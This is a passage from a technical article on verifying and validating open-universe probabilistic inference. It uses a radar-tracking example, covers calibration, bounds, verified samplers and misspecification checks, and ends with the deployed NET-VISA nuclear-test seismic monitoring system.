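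If the guide leaves out worlds that the model allows, the ELBO stays finite. Suppose a guide for the radar never includes a missed aircraft but is otherwise perfect. The system then reports a 0% chance of a missed aircraft instead of 39%. The guide's ELBO is lower than the best possible value by −log 0.607 = 0.5, but the engineer can't detect this shortfall because she doesn't know the best possible value.

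Pyro requires the guide and the model to use the same names, but this does not ensure that their ranges of values match. The original paper, *Pyro* (2018), sets almost no other conditions for the guide. In *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a tool that checks whether the ranges match by analysing the code without running it. They applied it to eight pairs of models and guides from Pyro's website, a small sample, but one that people use to learn the language. Six pairs met the conditions, one contained a bug, and one used the inference engine in a non-standard way.

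When the number of objects is unknown, the set of variables changes from run to run, and *Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) notes that even experts find it hard to build suitable guides. The paper splits the program into sub-programs, each with a fixed set of variables, and fits a separate guide to each. The radar program would have one sub-program for no aircraft, one for one aircraft, and so on. A Poisson distribution makes this list infinite, so a real computation has to stop at some count. Including all counts up to 15 leaves out 0.007% of the prior probability, a figure an assessor can check before any training starts.

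### Small cases with exact answers

The simplest way to check an engine is to run it on a problem with a known answer. Suitable problems include the urn, the single radar sweep and the burglary model, whose 477,190 distinct configurations a laptop can enumerate. After five blips, the ten-slot Pyro version of the radar model gives a 50% probability of five aircraft, instead of 46%. About 1,600 independent samples are enough to detect the difference.

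An even easier test is to run the engine with no evidence, which should reproduce the prior. This works even when the number of objects is unbounded, because the Poisson probabilities are known for every n. For r = 0.5, 10,000 steps of the correct walk estimate the mean number of missed aircraft with a standard error of about 0.016, so the faulty walk's mean of 1.0 would be easy to detect.

The rate r used in a test affects how easily the bug is found. At r = 0.01, the correct mean is 0.01 and the faulty mean is 0.0101, and telling them apart takes about 27 million steps. An engineer who tests with realistic rates for rare objects could easily miss the bug, although raising the rate to 2 would expose it within seconds.

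Exact answers are harder to compute for unbounded models when the answers must take evidence into account. In 2023, Fabian Zaiser, Andrzej Murawski and Luke Ong published a method that gives exact posteriors for many discrete models with Poisson counts and no loops, without cutting off the distribution at a maximum. But a correct answer on small cases is weak evidence that answers on large ones are correct, because a walk may take far longer to converge on large cases.

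### Simulation-based calibration

The next check needs no exact answers. Sean Talts, Michael Betancourt and colleagues described it in 2018. Its simplest version goes as follows:

1. Draw a world from the prior and simulate the blips it produces.
2. Give only the blips to the engine and take one sample from its posterior.
3. Compare the sample with the true world, for instance by the number of missed aircraft, and break ties with a coin toss.

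Given the blips, the true world and a correct posterior sample are two draws from the same distribution, so over many repetitions the true number should be larger than the sampled number half of the time. With the faulty birth move, it is larger only 42% of the time, and about 300 repetitions are enough to show this. In practice, one takes many posterior samples per repetition and checks that the true value is equally likely to have any rank among them. This also reveals posteriors that are too narrow or too wide.

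An engine that ignores the evidence and returns a sample from the prior passes this test, because the true world also comes from the prior. Martin Modrák and colleagues later showed that the test can detect this error if it also compares quantities that involve the data. For example, it could compare how closely the aircraft match the blips, since the true world would match them far better than a random world from the prior.

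Calibration works for an unbounded number of objects as long as the simulation halts. It tests the engine's average behaviour, though, and large worlds are rare. Twelve or more aircraft occur in 0.5% of simulated sweeps, so 300 repetitions would contain one or two such sweeps. An assessor who cares about crowded skies should run a separate test with a higher mean number of aircraft in the prior. The main obstacle is computing time, because every repetition is a complete run of the engine.

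### Fuzz testing the languages

Both checks can pass even when the language has faults that other models would trigger. Fuzz testing looks for such faults by feeding software large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Saikat Dutta, Owolabi Legunsen and colleagues did this in 2018 with a tool named ProbFuzz. It fills in templates to create random models and data, translates each model into several languages, and runs the translations. A crash, an invalid number or a clearly inaccurate result points to a possible bug.

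Researchers tested Stan and two languages for deep learning, Pyro and Edward. They first studied 118 previously reported bugs in these systems, then used the testing tool ProbFuzz to find 67 new ones. By the time of publication, developers had accepted 51 of their fixes, including some to the underlying libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. An engine can therefore give wrong answers because of a fault in a general-purpose library that people don't usually think of as part of it.

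ProbFuzz is of limited use for testing models with an unbounded number of objects. Stan programs have a fixed list of parameters, so any model that all three systems can run has one too, and ProbFuzz doesn't test the code that creates and deletes objects. One could still apply the same principle by generating random BLOG models whose number statements allow only a few objects, enumerating their worlds and comparing the results with the engine's.

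### Bounds that contain the true posterior

All of these tests can reveal an error, but passing them does not prove that a particular answer is right, whereas a guaranteed bound does. For the single radar sweep, we can compute the exact weight of every number of aircraft up to ten. Numbers above ten have a total prior probability of 1.4%, so they can add at most 1.4 percentage points to the total probability of the evidence, which would happen if every one of those worlds were certain to produce five blips. Adding the full 1.4 points gives a lower bound on the posterior probability of five aircraft, and adding nothing gives an upper bound, so the answer must lie between 43.0% and 46.3%. Computing the weights up to fifteen aircraft narrows the interval to between 46.31% and 46.33%.

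Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, extend this to continuous values and arbitrary recursion. Their tool, GuBPI, runs the program on intervals instead of numbers, such as 12 to 13 km for a position. It finds the lowest and highest weight that any trace in each interval can have, then adds up each set of weights to get lower and upper bounds. They prove that the bounds always contain the true posterior, and show that, under some conditions on the program, using small enough intervals makes the bounds as tight as one likes.

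In one example from Beutner and colleagues, a pedestrian is lost on a road, up to 3 km from home, and walks random distances back and forth until reaching home. A step counter records a total distance of about 1.1 km, and the task is to infer where the walk started. The number of random choices has no limit, as in an open-universe model. Pyro's version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a popular method for continuous variables, gave an answer outside the bounds, so it was wrong. The two sampling methods they compared had disagreed, and without the bounds it would have been hard to tell which to believe. Variational inference has a similar problem, because nobody knows in advance how close the best guide of a given form can get to the posterior.

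So the method works when the number of objects is unbounded, but the number of continuous choices limits it. Dividing the corridor into 1 km intervals gives 100 cases for one aircraft and 10 billion for five. The tool avoids some of this work by treating simple formulas symbolically, but it is far from able to handle a radar that runs for hours.

Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2025) present Diabolo, a tool with two methods for discrete programs that contain loops. The first unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and treats the remaining probability as in the radar example. It is fast, but it cannot bound the mean number of objects, because the remaining worlds might contain any number of them. The second looks for a bound on the probabilities that shrinks by a constant factor with each additional object. If it finds one, it can also bound the mean, but such a bound does not exist for every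 program. Neither method handles continuous positions, so for the radar example they can check only the counts.

#### Polynomial time, at a price

*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) presents a different way to compute guaranteed bounds. The user writes a list of constraints instead of a program. The constraints hold for all objects, including objects that nobody has named, such as "every aircraft is detected with probability at least 0.9". The algorithm then finds the tightest bounds on a query that it can prove with a limited kind of proof, which uses the fact that a sum of squares is never negative.

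The running time is polynomial in the number of named objects and constraints as long as the *quantifier rank* and the *degree* stay fixed. The quantifier rank is the largest number of distinct variables in any constraint, and the degree limits how many factors the polynomials in a proof may multiply together. Unnamed objects are interchangeable, so if no constraint mentions more than three objects at once, three made-up names can stand for all the unnamed objects in an infinite universe.

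This guarantee holds for an unbounded universe, but it answers a different question from BLOG's, because the constraints usually allow many distributions and the bounds have to hold for all of them. The main weakness, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge, is that the logic cannot express that two events are independent. The constraint above implies only that the radar misses both of any two given aircraft with probability at most 0.1, whereas with independent detections the probability would be at most 0.01. The language also has no number statement, so it cannot represent a Poisson number of aircraft. Nobody knows in advance which degree a query needs. A low degree may give bounds too loose to be useful, and each increase makes the computation larger.

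Not assuming independence is sometimes an advantage for an assessor. Heavy rain might hide both aircraft at once, in which case the 0.1 would still hold but the 0.01 would be wrong.

### Code with machine-checked proofs

The strongest check is a computer-verified proof that the inference code is correct. In 2023, Alexander Bagnall, Gordon Stewart and Anindya Banerjee produced one for Zar, a compiler that turns discrete probabilistic programs into samplers that use only fair coin flips. Their proof, written in Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, shows that the samplers produce each result with the right probability. The probabilistic programs may contain loops with no fixed limit, so the number of objects can be unbounded.

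Zar restarts whenever a run fails to match the evidence. A run has an 18% chance of matching one radar sweep with five blips, so a match takes about six attempts on average. If ten sweeps each had the same chance, matching all of them would take about 36 million. The proof is valid in both cases, but the sampler is useless in practice for ten sweeps.

ProbCompCert, which Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan also published in 2023, covers part of the Stan language. They verified several steps of the translation from a Stan model to the code that computes its density, and found an error in Stan's reference manual while doing so. Their proofs do not show that Stan's random walk has converged. Stan models also cannot represent an unbounded number of objects, because their list of parameters is fixed.

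More recent work concentrates on the basic components. SampCert (2025), by Markus de Medeiros and colleagues, contains verified code for drawing random numbers from two common distributions, with more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, another proof checker. Amazon Web Services uses it to protect private data, so verified samplers can work in commercial products. *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants*, presented by Zilken, Winkler and colleagues at a 2026 workshop, gives a way to prove that a sampler with loops is correct. It uses a distributional invariant, which is a property of the whole distribution that every pass through a loop preserves.

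None of these tools verifies a walk that creates and deletes aircraft with continuous positions. The parts of such a proof exist on paper, in Milch and Russell's theorem and in the one for Gen's moves, but these theorems don't rule out a typing error in the code. Even a fully verified walk would have a guarantee only for the long run. To trust the answer after a particular number of steps, an engineer would also need a proven upper bound on how many steps this walk, on this model, takes before its starting point has little effect on the answer.

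## Checking the model against the world

Even a fully verified inference engine would compute only what the model implies. Formal semantics, the rules that give a program its exact meaning, map the burglary model to a probability distribution over symbols, but neither these rules nor any proof about the program can connect the symbol `Earthquake` to real earthquakes.

### What the names refer to

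In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who give parts of their programs impressive names. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), that anyone who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. He advised programmers to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understands something.

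Renaming the symbols in the burglary model doesn't change its answers. If `Earthquake` becomes G1 and `Alarm` becomes G2, the probability of G1 after two alarms is still 32%. The same program could describe a hospital, with wards for regions, patients for houses, contaminated water for earthquakes and fever for alarms. Every theorem about the program would also hold for the hospital, so none of them is evidence about earthquakes.

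One can reply that a tester can use the names to decide what to measure. An engineer can fly a test aircraft through the radar corridor 200 times and estimate the detection rate to within about four percentage points. The engineer can also count blips while the corridor is closed to estimate the rate of false echoes, and use flight logs to find how long aircraft stay. Such tests provide some evidence for the names, which is all that McDermott asked for.

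But a model with correct detection rates can give wrong probabilities if it treats detections as independent when they are not. If rain hides every aircraft in one sweep out of ten, and the radar never misses one otherwise, the average detection rate is still 0.9. With five aircraft in the corridor, the model puts the chance of missing all five in a sweep at 1 in 100,000, but the true chance is 1 in 10.

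Some named quantities cannot be measured directly. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, examined a model of epileptic seizures that has a parameter for "epileptogenicity". Inference recovered some of the model's quantities from simulated recordings, but the simulations did not match the main features of real seizures recorded from 56 patients. Cai and colleagues concluded that nobody should read those quantities as facts about a particular patient.

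### From expert review to held-out cases

The easiest check is to have a radar specialist review the text, but the specialist is more likely to catch a wrong number than a missing type of object.

The engineer can then run the model forward without evidence and look at the worlds it produces. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends comparing histograms of simulated and real data before any inference, but warns that this can miss higher-order discrepancies. The radar model has such a discrepancy. An airliner at 800 km/h covers 2.2 km in a ten-second sweep, and the model's aircraft move by about 2 km, so the typical distance looks right. But each move in the model is independent of the last, so a simulated aircraft reverses direction in half of its sweeps, which a specialist watching the simulation would notice within a minute. After 25 sweeps, the airliner is 55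 km away, while the simulated aircraft is typically about 10 km from where it started.

After inference, the engineer can run a *posterior predictive check* by drawing worlds from the posterior, simulating new screens from them, and asking whether the real screen would stand out among the simulated ones. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) calls this one of the few diagnostics that are sensitive to a wrong simulator, but cautions that a failure may come from bad inference instead of a bad model, and that a pass is not enough to validate the model. The check is also too lenient when it uses the same data that was used to fit the model. Simulation-based calibration tests the inference code, but it cannot reveal a wrong simulator because it never uses the observed data (*Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*,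 2026).

Testing on held-out cases with known answers is more demanding. The engineer collects the cases where the system gave a probability of about 90% and counts how often it was right. Transponders can supply the answers for most aircraft, but not for those with transponders switched off. Checking high probabilities takes many cases because errors should be rare. Among 300 statements made with 99% confidence, only about three should be wrong. The 300 sweeps from one afternoon are not 300 independent cases, because most of the aircraft are the same.

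The last check is to change each assumed number and see how much the answers move. For a sweep with five blips and the original rates:

| Change to the model | Chance of at least one missed aircraft | Expected number of aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 5.0 |
| False echoes per sweep: 0.5 → 1 | 39% | 4.6 |
| Chance of detection: 0.9 → 0.8 | 63% | 5.4 |
| Average number of aircraft: 5 → 6 | 45% | 5.2 |

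If the safety rule depends on missed aircraft, the test flights matter much more than the count of false echoes. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that formal analyses of this kind are rare for the model itself, and that people often try whichever alternatives come to mind. It is also impossible to vary a number that the model does not contain.

### Nine false blips

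Suppose a noisier radar site has an average of 2 false blips per sweep in the model, with the other numbers unchanged. Five aircraft are in the corridor, and the radar detects all of them. A flock of birds is also crossing, and the screen shows nine more blips. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, the probability of nine or more false blips is 0.00024, or about one sweep in 4,200.

The system doesn't know which blips are false. It sees 14 blips, and the model allows only two sources for them. On average, 4.5 blips per sweep come from aircraft and 2 are false alarms, so each blip is real with probability 4.5/6.5, or 69%. Adding the 0.5 aircraft that the radar misses on average gives

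14 × 0.69 + 0.5 = 10.2

expected aircraft. The posterior probability that there are more than five is 99.3%. Every step of this calculation is correct, and about five of the aircraft do not exist.

Further sweeps make the error worse. Suppose a bird stays in roughly the same place. Under the model, each new blip near the last is about seven times as probable if it comes from an aircraft already there as if it is a new false alarm. The model's odds that the bird is an aircraft start at about 2 to 1 and reach thousands to one by the fifth sweep.

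An open-universe model covers unknown numbers of objects of known types, but not unknown types unless someone adds them to the model. No possible world of the radar model contains a bird, so the posterior probability of a bird is zero whatever appears on the screen.

Human experts have made the same mistake. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, later attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, but it did not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity rather than a new object of a known type, as Neptune had been.

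### When no possible world is the true one

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the worlds that a model allows. If none of the allowed settings is true, the posterior concentrates on the closest one as data accumulate. "Closest" means the setting θ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = E[log g(y) − log p(y | θ)],

where g is the true distribution of the data y, p is the model's, and the average runs over data from g. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for a finite list of candidate settings.

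Suppose a model allows a false-echo rate of either 1 or 2 per sweep, and the true rate is 1.5. Each sweep adds an average of 1.5 × log 2 − 1 = 0.04 to the log odds in favour of 2. Over a day of 8,640 sweeps, the log odds rise by about 340, so the posterior puts almost all its probability on 2, which is a third too high. More generally, Jewson points out that more data reduces the influence of a bad prior but usually does not correct a misspecified model.

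The closest setting may still be useful, since 2 is a passable estimate of 1.5. But *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the closest setting may have no sensible meaning, particularly when the data contain outliers or contamination, such as the birds.

The stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable. If false echoes arrive in groups, the variance of their number might be four times what a Poisson model assumes. An estimate of the average rate is then twice as uncertain as the posterior indicates, and a 95% interval contains the true average only 67% of the time. Collecting more data narrows the interval but does not raise this percentage.

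An engineer might train a neural network on simulated screens so that it does the inference instantly. Such a network can behave even less predictably than a converged random walk, which gives the answer that the model implies even if the model is wrong. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), when real data differ severely from the simulations, the network's output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model.

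### Adding an unknown source

The most direct remedy is to give the model another explanation for surplus blips. In BLOG, this takes a few lines:

```
type Unknown;
origin Timestep Seen(Unknown);
origin Unknown Other(Blip);

#Unknown(Seen = t) ~ Bernoulli(0.1);
#Blip(Other = u, Time = t) ~
  if Seen(u) == t then Poisson(8);
```

The model now assumes that in 10% of sweeps, an unknown source adds an average of eight blips, anywhere in the corridor. Given the screen with 14 blips, the probability that the source is present rises from 10% to 74%. Including the source lowers the expected number of aircraft from 10.2 to 6.2, much closer to the true five. But the 10% is a guess, and with 2% the expected number would be 8.4.

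The new type also has to behave somewhat like the real source of the blips. This one appears for a single sweep and scatters its blips evenly, so it would poorly explain a flock that hovers in one place for ten minutes. The engineer doesn't have to know that the source is a bird, but does have to assume something about how often it appears and how it shows up on the screen.

Radar engineers have used similar methods for years to handle unwanted echoes, which they call *clutter*. *Multi-Target Tracking with Time-Varying Clutter Rate and Detection Profile* (2015) treats clutter as a population of false targets, with its own births, deaths and detection probabilities. The tracker in *Multiple Object Tracking in Unknown Backgrounds with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2017) estimates the clutter rate as it runs. In one comparison, tracking with a guessed clutter rate missed several objects that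 tracking with the correct rate found.

Learning the rate would help with the flock. If the system had learned a rate of 9 false blips per sweep, each of the 14 blips would be real with probability 1/3, and the expected number of aircraft would be 5.2. But if the birds left and the system still used the rate of 9, the expected number would be only 2.8 when the screen showed five detected aircraft and two false blips. The 2017 tracker also requires that clutter and detection rates not change too quickly.

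Other remedies change how much the data count. A *tempered* posterior raises the likelihood to a power w below one:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w.

For the false echoes that arrive in flocks, w = 1/4 doubles the width of the interval and restores its 95% coverage. In tracking, the same w means that four consistent blips shift the odds as much as one did before. The system would be slower to mistake a bird for an aircraft, but also slower to accept a real aircraft, which could be the more dangerous delay. Jewson adds that a single w generally cannot correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

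*Robust* methods limit the influence of individual odd observations. Ordinary Bayesian updating penalises a setting by −log p for each observation, where p is the probability the setting gives that observation. The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so one extreme reading can dominate the result. Jewson reviews two kinds of solution, namely distributions that make extreme readings less improbable and scoring rules that replace the logarithm. The radar model already has some protection, because it can explain a stray blip as a false alarm. This does not solve the problem of the flock, which produces nine stray blips that the model explains better as aircraft than as false alarms.

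### How often alarms catch a wrong model

A system can also raise an alarm when the evidence is very improbable under its model. In the radar example, the probability of 14 or more blips is 0.7%, about thirty times the probability of nine or more false ones, largely because the number of aircraft is uncertain and extra blips could come from real aircraft. With a sweep every ten seconds, an alarm triggered by 14 or more blips would sound about every 23 minutes even when nothing was wrong.

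Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, measured how well such alarms work for models of epidemics. Their method trains a neural network on simulated data to estimate how probable any dataset is under a model. It rejects the model at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of simulated datasets are less probable than the real one. They simulated 1,000 small outbreaks from a model in which people catch a disease, recover and stay immune, then tested five models on each. These are the rejection rates after a correction for running five tests:

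| Model tested | Rejected |
|---|---|
| The true model | 3.6% |
| Risk of infection does not depend on how many people are ill | 42.0% |
| Nobody recovers | 41.9% |
| People have an incubation period | 35.1% |
| People can lose their immunity | 3.7% |

The alarm therefore missed each wrong model in more than half of the outbreaks. The last two models can closely approximate the true one, which makes them harder to reject but also less harmful. The model with a constant risk of infection gets the basic mechanism of an epidemic wrong, yet the alarm missed it in 58% of the outbreaks. Choosing the model with the smallest prediction error would have been worse, selecting the constant-risk model in 90% of trials and the model without recovery in the other 10%.

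Chatha and colleagues also studied a real influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha in 1971. Of 284 islanders, 273 fell ill, and 92 of them had two attacks. The alarm used only smoothed counts of new cases and did not reject a model in which nobody can catch the disease twice, even though the second attacks in the medical records refute it. Model comparison did better, but it required someone to write six alternative models that allow a second illness. It found strong evidence against the model without reinfection relative to five of them.

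Estimating a model's noise level from data can hide faults in the model. *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) studies systems that reconstruct something hidden, such as terrain, from indirect measurements. The model builds the hidden shape from a fixed set of simpler shapes. If the real terrain has features that the set cannot express, the estimated noise level rises to account for them. The model's intervals for new measurements then still contain them about as often as they should, but its intervals for the terrain miss the true values too often. In the paper's simulations, the share of true terrain values inside their intervals fell from 85% to 33%, while the coverage of measurements changed by only two percentage points.

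They then tested 36 set-ups on real topographic data, and 32 produced seriously wrong reconstructions. Cross-validation flagged 8 of the 32, and a check on held-out measurements flagged 5. Their own test uses the pattern of the unexplained remainder instead of its size, because pure noise should be equally strong in every direction. With 100 sets of measurements, it flagged 31 of the 32, but also the other four set-ups, whose models were slightly but harmlessly wrong. The test cannot detect a remainder that looks just like noise. It also requires a known, linear measurement process, so it doesn't apply directly to blips of unknown origin.

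Another approach, from *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), is to compare the ordinary posterior with one that can keep a mixture of settings if the mixture predicts better. If the model is right and there is enough data, the two should make nearly the same predictions. In a simulated seismic survey with 16 sensors and 256 travel times, the two posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions. With wrong positions, they differed clearly, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. The comparison only doubles the amount of computation, but a formal test would have required too much for this survey, so Liu and colleagues compared the results by eye.

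They leave open how to find out which part of a model is wrong. In the radar example, an engineer can go back to the separate measurements. If the corridor is closed while the birds are crossing, all nine blips must be false, and the relevant probability is 0.024% instead of 0.7%.

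## A deployed system: NET-VISA and nuclear test monitoring

NET-VISA, an open-universe model, has been part of daily nuclear test monitoring since 2018, so its performance is on record. It searches data from sensors around the world for earthquakes and explosions. It runs in Vienna at the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not yet entered into force, but CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321.

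Software first turns each seismic station's recording into a list of *detections*, moments when the signal rises well above its recent average. Each detection has a time, a strength, a direction and a "slowness", which indicates how far away the source was. The next step, network processing, must work out how many events there were and which detections came from each. In one week of March 2009, the network produced about 120,000 detections, and human analysts confirmed 832 events. Up to 90% of detections are false. The problem resembles the one in the radar example, except that there are about 120 stations and each event can send out many kinds of wave.

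For most of the network's history, a program called Global Association has done the network processing. It searches a grid of points on the globe for groups of detections that fit together. Analysts then delete its false events, correct the others and add those it missed. They save all confirmed events in a full list, but the official Reviewed Event Bulletin contains only those that meet further rules, such as detection by at least three of the network's primary stations.

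Arora, Russell and Sudderth report in *NET-VISA* that the automatic system missed nearly a third of the events of interest and that about half of the events it listed were spurious. They began work on a replacement in 2009, partly with CTBTO money. The replacement finds and locates events, but member states judge whether an event was a nuclear test, using other evidence such as radioactive gases.

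### From an event to a list of detections

The thesis *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* calls NET-VISA an open-universe probability model, and Russell prints a simplified version in BLOG. In the notation of the radar example, the core of a model for one day is:

```
#Event ~ Poisson(110);
random Boolean Natural(Event e) ~ BooleanDistrib(0.999);
random Place Location(Event e) ~
  if Natural(e) then HistoricalMap() else UniformOnEarth();
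#Detection(Source = e, Wave = w, Station = s) ~
  Bernoulli(DetectionProb(e, w, s));
#Detection(Station = s) ~ Poisson(FalseRate(s));
```

The model assumes an average of 4.6 events an hour. The map of past events supplies 99.9% of the location prior, and the other 0.1% is uniform over the Earth's surface to allow for explosions and earthquakes in new places. Events start at magnitude 2 and become ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. All depths from 0 to 700 km are equally probable.

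An event can produce up to 14 types of wave at every station. The chance of detecting each one depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. Arora and colleagues estimated this relationship separately for each station and wave type, drawing on the global average for stations with little data. If a station that should have detected an event recorded nothing, NET-VISA counts this as evidence against the event, whereas classical methods typically ignore it.

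When a station does detect a wave, the model gives its arrival time as

arrival time = event time + T(depth, distance) + error,

where T comes from a standard table of seismic travel times. The error follows a Laplace distribution, which allows more large errors than a normal distribution and fitted the data better. Direction and slowness have similar error terms.

The model gives each station its own average rate of false detections. It has a separate category for echoes in the tail of a strong signal (*coda*), because these arrive soon after a real wave and from a similar direction. Without that category, the system would mistakenly infer extra events to explain the echoes.

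The assumptions are explicit enough for an outsider to check, and one of them does not fit the data. The model assumes 4.6 events an hour, with magnitudes starting at 2 and events becoming ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. A week should therefore contain about 77 events of magnitude 3 or more, but analysts found 722 in the March 2009 week. The developers apparently took the hourly rate from events that analysts had found, most of them above magnitude 3, and applied it to the whole range from magnitude 2 up. This makes the prior probability of an event of magnitude 3 or more about nine times too low. Strong evidence from detections easily outweighs this error, but it could matter for a faint event.

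### Searching for the best explanation

NET-VISA does not use BLOG's general inference engine. Its own algorithm gives every proposed event a score, the probability of the world with the event divided by the probability of the world where the event does not exist and its detections are noise. In logarithms, the score is a sum:

log score = log prior + Σ log(1 − p) + Σ log(p × f_event / f_noise).

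The first sum covers the stations that failed to detect the wave, and the second covers those that detected it. p is the probability of detection, and the two f's are the densities of the measured arrival if it came from the event and if it came from noise. Suppose a station detects 80% of such events and has ten false detections an hour. If it recorded nothing, the log score falls by 1.6. If it recorded a wave at almost exactly the predicted moment, where the density is 0.5 per second, the score rises by 5.0 from the timing alone.

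The search has four moves, two of which resemble the birth and death of aircraft in the radar example:

- **Birth** takes each detection in turn, assumes that it is the first wave from an event at the surface, and calculates where and when that event would have happened. It then tries nearby places and magnitudes of 3 and 4, and keeps the candidate with the best score.
- **Improve-arrival** assigns each detection to the event and wave type that explain it best, or to noise if no event does.
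- **Improve-event** tries 100 random changes to an event's place, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best.
- **Death** deletes every event with a log score below zero.

The algorithm processes the data in 30-minute windows that overlap by half. Apart from births, it makes only changes that improve the score. Arora and colleagues report that this greedy search was faster and more accurate than the simple random walks they tried. But the convergence theorems for random walks don't apply to it, and it outputs a single best explanation without probabilities for the alternatives. They concede that this is "not fully Bayesian in spirit".

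Choosing a single best world also brings back the problem of units. The prior for an event is a density per kilometre of depth, among other things, and the world without the event has no such factor. By the published formula, measuring depth in metres would lower every log score by 6.9, and the death move would delete many more events. The cutoff of zero between real and false events therefore depends on the choice of units, and someone has to test it on data. Arora and colleagues vary the cutoff to show how many real events the system finds for a given share of false ones.

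An assessor can also calculate the score for the analysts' solution, to help tell whether an error comes from the model or the search. In 2009 only three stations helped to locate a small event north of New Zealand. The analysts' solution had a log score of 13.3. NET-VISA's was about two degrees away and scored 16.0, while Global Association's was eight degrees away and scored −1.8. If NET-VISA's location was wrong, the error came from the model, because the search had found a solution that scored higher than the analysts'. If the analysts' solution had scored higher, the error would have come from the search.

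### Tests on past data

The table gives the share of known events that each system found.

| Data | Reference list | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, March 2009 | Analysts' full list, 832 events | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| 2009, magnitude 3 to 4 | 27,294 events | 72.6% | 88.9% |
| 27.5 hours from the March 2011 Tohoku earthquake | Reviewed bulletin, 1,078 events | 69.3% | 80.0% |
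| Three months, 2012 | Reviewed bulletin, 7,898 events | 75.0% | 86.3% |
| 2013 | Independently located events, 292 | 33.9% | 46.2% |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | Reviewed bulletin | 69.8% | 86.4% |

The developers ran the first test themselves, training the model on eleven weeks of data and testing it on a separate week. NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than Global Association at the same rate of false events, and the average location error was nearly the same (97 km against 99 km). Part of the advantage came from Global Association's rule that the network's auxiliary stations cannot start an event. NET-VISA did slightly worse on very deep events, finding 17 of the 31 below 400 km while Global Association found 20.

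Russell reports results for all of 2009. Among events of magnitude 3 to 4, Global Association missed 27.4%, or roughly 7,500, and NET-VISA missed 11.1%, or roughly 3,000. He doesn't say which list of events the misses were counted against, though it was presumably the analysts'. He also doesn't give the number of false events, and a low miss rate is hard to judge without it.

CTBTO staff carried out the 2011 and 2012 tests with their own matching rules, and Arora and colleagues published the results. After the Tohoku earthquake, 862 of NET-VISA's 876 events matched the reviewed bulletin, compared with 747 of Global Association's 1,208. Keeping up with that many aftershocks took a machine with 160 processor cores.

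All these comparisons treat the analysts' work as ground truth, although analysts miss events too. A denser US network recorded 13 earthquakes of magnitude 3.0 to 4.5 in the continental United States during the March 2009 week. NET-VISA found seven of them, and the analysts found only one. Some of the events counted as false in the other tests are therefore real.

The test on 2013 data avoids this problem by using events that other networks had located to within 5 km. Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, report that NET-VISA found 135 of the 292 events, the analysts 126 and Global Association 99. About half of the events were in none of the three lists. NET-VISA's locations were off by 98 km on average, compared with 81 km for Global Association and 21 km for the analysts. NET-VISA's error was also larger on the 93 events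 that all three found, so it is not just a result of finding harder events. A map in Russell's article shows NET-VISA's location for North Korea's 2013 nuclear test 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance, but its locations are usually much less accurate.

### In daily use

Before NET-VISA went into operation, two analysts tested it in two trials. In the first, they reviewed 116 NET-VISA events from three days of data, all missing from the analysts' full list, and accepted 42 as real. Six of the 42 also met the rules for the reviewed bulletin. For the second trial, the organisers took five days of data and removed the events that analysts had found with a separate scanning tool. NET-VISA produced 177 extra events, of which the analysts accepted 75, and 33 met the rules.

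NET-VISA began producing its own bulletin in July 2017, and all analysts started using it in January 2018. They still reviewed Global Association's list first, then used a "NET-VISA button" to see any events that the older program had missed.

From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's bulletin contained 86.4% of the events in the reviewed bulletin and Global Association's contained 69.8%, so NET-VISA missed 55% fewer of them. The share of automatic events absent from the reviewed bulletin was 52.5% for NET-VISA and 55.9% for Global Association. NET-VISA's gain therefore came mostly from finding more events. Some of the NET-VISA events absent from the reviewed bulletin were real but failed its rules.

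The reference for these figures depended on both systems, since analysts had started from one system's list and then added events from the other's. But this bias cannot explain all of NET-VISA's advantage, because NET-VISA also matched the reviewed bulletin better than Global Association did in the test on 2013 data, and analysts had compiled that bulletin without using NET-VISA's events.

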